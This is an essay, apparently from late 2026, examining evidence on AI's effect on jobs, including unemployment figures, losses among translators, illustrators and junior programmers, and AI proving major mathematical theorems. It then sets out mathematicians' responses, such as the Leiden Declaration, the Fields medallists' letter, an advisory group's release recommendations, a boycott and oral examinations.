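Unemployment, the most familiar measure, shows almost no sign of trouble. The US rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down a tenth of a point. But Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force, and that employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls than in October. Only people who have no job and are looking for one count as unemployed, so the rate also misses a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in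 a café. The rate is good evidence that AI has not caused mass unemployment, but it is nearly useless for detecting damage to a particular profession.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in an economy with well over 100 million jobs. The monthly number isn't rising steadily either. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reached a record 38,579 in May 2026, then fell to 1,265 in October, the lowest of the year.

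Such counts depend on what companies choose to announce. An executive who wants to impress investors can blame AI for cuts that had other causes, and one who fears bad publicity can leave AI out. A company that cuts jobs to pay for data centres might truthfully cite AI even if no AI does the work of the people it cut. The counts also omit jobs that companies quietly leave unfilled. In Goldman's own model, which is meant to include these, AI's net drag in June was about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. Goldman sees the effects in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Its economists expect displacement to have a larger impact after 2027, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026).

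The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US estimated how many white-collar jobs there would be now if employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. Their estimate was about 33.4 million, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million, as Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

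The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, as the Stanford economists did. Even if each of Goldman's 208,000 layoffs had eliminated a white-collar job, they would account for only a seventh of the shortfall. The entry-level share of job advertisements was also 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use a lot of AI, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

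The number of missing jobs depends heavily on the trend used. Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier found twice as many in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. He based his trend on growth between 2015 and 2019, which were good years, whereas a trend from 2005 includes the financial crisis. He wrote that even a generous reduction would leave 2 million missing. That is still more than the institute's later estimate, although the two calculations may not cover exactly the same industries.

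Neither trend shows why the jobs are missing. The November report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that output in the core white-collar industries kept growing while employment fell 1.9% from its peak, which suggests that weak demand alone doesn't explain the decline. But companies that hired too many people in 2021 could also cut staff without producing less, so these figures don't establish that AI is the cause.

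Students seem to have grown wary of computer science. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% this autumn, while total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The subject had been booming. MarketWatch (2026) reported that the number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped by 17% in a year. At Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 seniors are majoring in the subject this year, compared with 34 juniors.

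The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists other pressures on enrolment, such as the cost of college and new limits on federal loans for graduate students, but fear of AI better explains why undergraduates are leaving computer science in particular. The loan limits apply to graduate students, and cost should have hurt other subjects as well. But the figures measure what 18-year-olds expect, and if they are wrong, employers could be short of programmers in 2030.

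### Translators, illustrators and junior programmers

Translators were arguably the first to be affected. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared local labour markets across the United States between 2010 and 2023 and found that the number of translators grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimate that without machine translation there would have been about 28,000 more translating jobs by 2023. Most of this effect came before ChatGPT existed, and it slowed the profession's growth without shrinking it.

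The best evidence on illustrators comes from freelance work. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied more than a million job posts on a large online platform. After image generators such as Midjourney came out in 2022, posts for image creation fell by 17% relative to posts for work that AI couldn't do. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to the same group. The remaining jobs tended to be more complex and better paid, but more freelancers competed for each one.

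None of these losses would appear in Goldman's count, because a client who makes a picture with AI doesn't lay anyone off. They can also happen quickly. Iscenko and Curto Millet are probably right that a large company can't replace its junior staff with a chatbot in six months, but a person who needs a logo can stop hiring illustrators in an afternoon.

Junior programmers are the clearest case among salaried staff, although it is hard to separate AI's effect from other causes. Young software developers were one of the Stanford economists' two main examples, and even they attribute that group's steep decline to several factors besides AI. In New York City, advertisements for entry-level jobs in "computer and mathematical" occupations have fallen by 49% since 2022, according to Center for an Urban Future research described in *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins,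 2026). Hardly anyone in that category is a mathematician. Wilkins points out that technology companies were also undoing their pandemic hiring, and doubts that the jobs would return if chatbots disappeared.

These workers were hit early because many customers will accept work that is good enough. In 2022 no image generator could match a first-rate illustrator, but somebody who wanted a picture for a newsletter didn't need one. A proof that is 95% right, however, doesn't establish the theorem, so AI was of little use to mathematicians until it was very good. Then it solved a problem from 1946, and six months later it had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

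The premise that mathematicians were first is false as a claim about jobs. Translators, illustrators and probably junior programmers began losing work years ago, while mathematicians have not yet lost a measurable number of posts. AI was affecting customer service work by about 2023, three years before the 2026 news from mathematics.

### The first profession whose best work AI matched

Sutherland could reply that his claim was about the people at the top of a field. In illustration and programming, AI took over routine work and left those people alone or even raised their pay, whereas in mathematics it started with what the best people do. A proof that had eluded every mathematician for 167 years at least raises the possibility that AI might one day do a senior lawyer's work, in a way that a junior illustrator's lost commission could not.

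It seems fair to call mathematicians the first research profession to have its best work matched by AI across most of the field, at least in proving theorems that somebody has already stated. Earlier candidates were narrower. The Go program AlphaGo was skilled only at playing a game. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could, a problem that some biologists had worked on for their whole careers. This was expert research, but it was one task within biology, and structural biologists went on to use the predictions in their other work. AI's results in mathematics came from general models and range across number theory, geometry, networks and fluid flow.

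The warning therefore applies to fewer people than Sutherland's wording suggests. It matters most to experts who felt safe because AI had only replaced beginners. A trainee solicitor can learn more from what has happened to young programmers than from what has happened to mathematicians, because employers in both law and programming used to hire graduates for routine work and train them on it.

The warning from mathematics was also short. Theoretical physicists saw AI catch up with them on calculations within months of its successes in mathematics, which left them little time to prepare. Some of the mathematicians who might have warned them were still arguing about what had happened to their own subject.

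### The order that experts expected

Few AI researchers expected AI to affect mathematicians this early. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 of them when machines would be able to do various kinds of work (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2018). The median forecasts were 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for working in a shop, 2053 for surgery, and around 2060 for mathematics research. The researchers expected machines to take even longer to be able to do AI research.

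In fairness to the forecasters, the question about mathematics required AI to routinely come up with theorems and prove them. AI has not clearly met that standard, since there is still little evidence that it can choose good questions. The forecasters also did well on translation, which they expected AI to master by about 2024.

In 2023 Grace and another group of colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers more definite questions for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent thought it would take AI 17 years to install the electrical wiring in a new house, and 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's agents solved one of those problems three years after the survey. Electricians still wire houses, and data centre construction has made them busier.

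The respondents seem to have ranked jobs by how hard they are for people. Most adults can learn to drive and very few can do research in mathematics, so driving looked easier. But driving relies on sight, hand control and a sense of what other people are about to do, abilities that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years and that we barely notice using. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, made this point in the 1980s. Mathematics is hard for people partly because our brains did not evolve to do it, which does not hinder a machine.

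A forecaster today could predict which occupations AI will affect by how easily their work can be checked, rather than by how hard people find it. That accounts for mathematics and programming, but not for translation and illustration. No program can check whether a translation reads well or a drawing is charming, yet translators and illustrators lost work early because AI companies had billions of sentences and pictures for their models to imitate, and customers weren't fussy. AI can evidently affect a profession by imitating its ordinary work cheaply or by practising its hardest work and having the answers checked, and a profession may be vulnerable to only one of these.

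Predictions about which jobs AI will displace next should therefore be tentative, and should treat the parts of a profession separately. A law firm's partners may be right that no program can check their advice, but their standard contracts are more like the illustrator's newsletter pictures, because there are plenty of examples to copy and clients would be happy to pay less. The 20 years it takes to learn the partners' work isn't enough to show that the work is safe, since the same reasoning led people to expect AI to displace truck drivers before mathematicians.

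## How mathematicians responded and what other professions can use

Mathematicians had no established procedure for responding to AI's success in their field, unlike miners, who put on breathing apparatus and left the mine when a canary collapsed. Since June 2026 mathematicians have tried a code of conduct, a protest letter, negotiation and refusal. Experts in other fields can at least look at how much each has achieved.

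### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others met in Leiden to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. A working group of 16 then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which came out on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union, the worldwide body for mathematics, endorsed it.

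The drafters name five features of mathematics they want to keep. Proofs give certainty and understanding. Every result has authors who take the credit and the responsibility. Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians judge one another's work by shared standards. They also choose their own questions. The drafters think AI threatens all five. For example, if a company announces a result in a press release without a paper, nobody outside the company can evaluate it.

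They direct most of their requests to other mathematicians, asking them to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for every argument they publish, and find and credit the human work behind an AI result. They want professional bodies to draw up agreements that let authors keep their papers out of training data, and governments to regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing. They ask companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another, and to let employees speak openly about company policy. They also doubt the premise that skill at proving theorems will extend to reasoning in general, calling it an "assumption."

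No AI company seems to have replied publicly to the Leiden Declaration. Its *Signatories* page lists 4,487 names, but companies kept announcing results in the way the drafters had criticised. Michael Harris, one of the drafters, credits the declaration with giving mathematicians with dissenting views a public platform they had lacked, in his August newsletter, Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*.

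### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medal winners published a much shorter declaration. Tao (2026) gives the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and explains that the signatories wanted to consult more widely, as the Leiden group had, but felt they had no time.

The medallists concede that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object that AI companies treat the solution as the goal. For mathematicians, a solved problem used to be a sign that somebody had understood something new. Others would then spend years simplifying the argument, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Companies rush to announce solutions, often without a proper write-up or citations, and rely on willing mathematicians to do the rest.

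The medallists also expect other scientific and creative professions to have the same trouble as mathematics. They argue that in many occupations, years of training have produced both a piece of work and a person who understands it, and that AI can increasingly supply the work without producing the person.

More than 7,000 people had signed the letter within a week, but it contains no demand that a company could accept or refuse. It ends by calling on mathematicians, companies and society to address the issues urgently, which is easy to agree with but can't be enforced.

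Timothy Gowers did not sign and wrote a post explaining why. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen argues that mathematicians' idea of a valid proof has changed several times. One accepted proof, the classification of finite simple groups, runs to thousands of pages and is more than any one person can fully absorb. But people wrote that proof, and each part had at least one author who understood it, while an AI proof may have no such person for any of its parts.

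Cowen disputes the medallists' claim that the people who control AI will largely decide whether it helps or harms mathematics, and he says they give no argument for it. OpenAI's next actions provide some evidence on this question.

### The advisory group

According to Martin Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), OpenAI responded to the letter by trying to set up a group of mathematicians to advise it. Hairer had signed the letter seven months after he was quoted calling mathematics "quite 'safe'". The mathematicians OpenAI approached preferred to be independent, OpenAI agreed, and nine people formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), including Gowers, Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group and gives it legal and technical help. Members are unpaid and can speak freely, except about what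 they are told in confidence. Melanie Matchett Wood, another member, said the group would advise any AI company that needed it (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced the group on 21 September and disclosed that a model the company had begun training on 28 August had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI wanted the group's advice on how to release the solutions. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики* ("OpenAI creates an advisory group on mathematics"), quotes the company as saying that the group would not be responsible for advising it on the pace of its internal progress.

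Hairer expected companies to use whatever the group said as publicity, and knew they could ignore it. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about shoddy releases and then decline to say how to do better. He also thought a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites". A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that the companies could easily have hired academics to teach them scholarly standards if they had been at all interested.

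The group asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies, and published its recommendations on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest is for companies that carry on regardless. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should publish it in the normal way and give talks about it. If nobody does, the company should:

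- search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever had them first, even if the model found them independently;
- have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper, and supply a formal proof as far as possible;
- deposit the work in a repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- explain how it chose the problems and, if it releases many results at once, how many comparable ones the model failed to solve;
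- help to pay for people to understand the results.

Existing non-profit bodies would decide who got the money, so that companies could not steer the research. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026), a Spanish summary, mentions grants and conferences as possible uses for the money. The group also wants fair access to the models, so that mathematics does not divide into researchers who have the best ones and those who don't.

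OpenAI released its results a week later, on 6 October. There were far more than 100, so it had not stopped. Many came with Lean proofs, but so had the ten results in August, before the group existed. The public learned roughly how many problems the model had attempted, and so how often it had failed, which is the change that looks most like a response to the advice.

The same recommendations were available to Anthropic in November, when Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean library met the request for a formal proof about as thoroughly as possible, but it came without a conventional paper.

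Negotiation seems to have slightly changed how OpenAI presents its results but not how fast it produces them, which is what OpenAI had said at the outset.

### Refusing to cooperate

The day after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central request. The association called the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

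Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had proposed something similar two months earlier. In an essay published the day after OpenAI's ten August results and quoted by Coda Story, Chu called language models "an existential threat to the mathematical community". Silicon Reckoner reports that Chu wants mathematicians to refuse work, gifts and partnerships from AI companies, and to use language models judiciously or not at all. Chu has also called for a moratorium on asking the models to prove new theorems. Max Weinreich of the City University of New York goes further and wants mathematicians to use their intellectual authority to oppose the development of AI.

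The association's members promise not to work for AI companies and to avoid using those companies' models in research, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* ("More than a thousand mathematicians pledge not to use AI"). On 21 October, however, 654 of the association's 1,008 members used no AI in their research (Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026)).

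That is tiny for a boycott, though impressive for a new organisation. Saunders accepts a rough guess that 250,000 people alive have a doctorate in mathematics, so the members are about 0.4% of them. An AI company can easily hire from the rest, and it may not need many, since most of the October results took one prompt to one agent. The boycott puts its own members at a disadvantage, especially students who see others publish more with AI's help. Even people who dislike the industry are divided over using its products. At a number theory conference in Utah in August, Harris found that almost everyone hated the industry, but all four colleagues he had lunch with one day paid for AI subscriptions and used them in their research.

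A boycott is more likely to hurt AI companies by withholding approval. Ila Varma of the University of Toronto complained to Coda Story that companies are using mathematics, against many mathematicians' wishes, to tell the public that AI is intelligent. OpenAI asked Gowers to comment on its unit distance result, and his praise reached newspapers that could not have judged the proof. If everyone of his standing had declined, the announcement would have been less convincing. Lean weakens this threat because it can certify that a proof is correct, but a company still needs someone respected to say that the theorem matters.

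So far, no company has visibly changed course because of the refusals. But the association is only a few months old, and this year's doctoral students have not yet decided where to work.

### Hiring and examining in person

Mathematicians can change how they judge one another without a company's permission. Etingof and Gerovitch argue that the profession should give up its "ownership culture", in which standing depends on publications and on being first to prove a result. They want departments to base hiring and the training and assessment of doctoral students on sustained mathematical interaction, including talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and collaboration. Papers would still count, but not as decisive evidence of ability.

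A committee can no longer tell from an excellent paper how much of it the candidate understands, but an hour of questions at a blackboard would probably show this. The committee could ask why the proof needs a certain assumption, or what happens in the next dimension up. A candidate who has only read an AI's proof will fairly soon be unable to answer.

Interviewing every applicant takes a lot of time. If 300 people apply for a post and three professors interview each of them for an hour, that takes 900 hours of professors' time. Interviewing only the best 15 takes 45 hours, but the department then has to choose those 15 some other way, probably by their papers. It could use reference letters instead, but that would favour students with famous advisers. Interviews also favour people who are confident and fluent in the committee's language, and some very good mathematicians are neither.

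These are still proposals, and they would not create any jobs. But of everything mathematicians have suggested, testing people on their own work is the easiest for other professions to copy. A history department can examine students on their dissertations, and a law firm can ask a trainee to defend a memo without notes. Neither needs OpenAI's cooperation. Such tests would be expensive in large undergraduate courses, and universities with tight budgets may prefer not to find out whether their students understand what they submit.

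### Prestige and licences

OpenAI responded to the mathematicians' letter within ten days, which few professions could expect. Mathematicians are a small community with an international union and a few dozen people whose opinions the rest take seriously. The companies also wanted their approval. The physicist John Fletcher told Coda Story that mathematicians have a great deal of influence because of their reputation for being cleverer than everyone else.

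Accountants have no equivalent of the Fields Medal, and a letter from 25 translators would not embarrass any AI company. Even with all their advantages, mathematicians obtained only a consultation.

Lawyers and doctors may have some leverage that mathematicians lack. Lawyers could in principle refuse to write the tasks and marking criteria that AI companies pay them for, but a company needs to recruit only a few hundred lawyers, and the United States alone has over a million.

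A licence is stronger protection. Saunders thinks no profession can expect the world to forgo AI's results while its members adjust, but he allows that some have had a weaker version of that deal. His example is American physicians after the Flexner Report, a 1910 study of medical schools that led many schools to close. The state decides who may practise, and the profession helps to write the rules. Radiologists already benefit from this through Medicare's rule on who does the final reading of a scan.

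But a licensing rule can preserve the need for a professional's signature without preserving the number of jobs. If AI lets each lawyer check five times as many contracts, a rule that a lawyer must approve every contract still leaves work for only a fifth as many lawyers, unless clients want more contracts. The rule also doesn't protect trainees, who can't sign yet, or prevent people from asking a chatbot about their lease and acting on the answer.

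Most researchers have neither a famous prize nor a licence, and would struggle to get either. Governments license doctors because patients can't easily tell a good doctor from a dangerous one, but it is hard to make the same case for licensing medieval historians. Academics do, however, decide who gets a degree, whom to hire and what a journal will print, so they can require authors to disclose their use of AI and the number of failed attempts, much as the Leiden group and AGMAI recommended.

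Mathematicians have one more advantage that is hard to copy. A profession can more easily be defiant when its members have other job options, and according to Etingof and Gerovitch, mathematicians who leave academia have historically found good jobs easily.

### Who will pay for understanding

Saunders wants the rest of the university to read the medallists' letter as a preview of what it may face. His title asks whether mathematicians have just discovered they are humanists. The question is fair because, when AI can produce the theorems, mathematicians have to defend their work by arguing that human understanding matters, as historians and philosophers have argued to sceptical administrators for decades.

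Saunders's test is whether anyone will pay for understanding, by which he means having a person who can say what a result means, how it fits with everything else and what to do next. The letter says such people are scarce, and he argues that "scarce things with buyers get paid for". If there are no buyers, he sees no reason to hold the machines back.

Charging for explanations works better in some professions than in others. A client who is about to sign a contract will pay to have it explained because the client benefits directly. A clear explanation of a proof benefits everyone who reads it, now or in 50 years, so no single reader has a reason to cover the cost. Economists call this a public good, and markets usually provide too little of it. Understanding mathematics, or the causes of the First World War, can therefore be valuable even if it has no buyers, but governments, universities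 or donors then have to pay for it, as they mostly do now.

AGMAI says the companies should contribute, since they create the backlog. The cost looks manageable. Suppose each of the 372 October results took a mathematician three months to digest, at an invented cost of $10,000 a month. The total would be about $11 million, and OpenAI spent millions on computing for Navier–Stokes alone. Finding willing mathematicians would be harder, since more than half of the early-career respondents to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology survey did not want that kind of work as their main creative task.

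### What a delay would cost other people

Any profession that asks AI companies to slow down will be accused of protecting itself at everyone else's expense. Saunders says the crudest version of the mathematicians' case amounts to holding back human knowledge so that 250,000 people can keep doing "free-range, grass-fed math", though he adds that the letter mostly doesn't ask for this. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician who admits he fears for his own job, makes the objection more gently in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he would not leave problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

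Cowen uses the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the effects of a policy that people see and those they don't. A doctoral student whose problem an AI has solved is easy to see and sympathise with, but nobody can identify the person who would have used a theorem that a moratorium prevented.

Delaying a result in pure mathematics probably does little harm. Engineers did not need to know whether an idealised fluid can develop a singularity, and most physicists were indifferent to the Yang–Mills proof. Some results will have applications, but often decades later, when a year's delay may matter little. The Leiden drafters say openly that their values may be worth a delay.

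Doctors could not say the same so easily. In the Swedish screening trial, AI helped radiologists find more cancers. A moratorium to protect radiologists' jobs would leave such cancers undetected for longer, and some would probably do harm. The more useful a profession's work is to other people, the weaker its case for slowing AI down, even though its members have as much to lose as mathematicians.

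But if students stop entering a field, and AI then makes a mistake in it or reaches a result that nobody can apply, everyone is worse off, and training new experts takes years. That is a reason to keep paying people to learn the subject. It is a much weaker reason to withhold results from them. Although AGMAI objects to how the companies work, it calls for any significant results they produce to be released as soon as possible.
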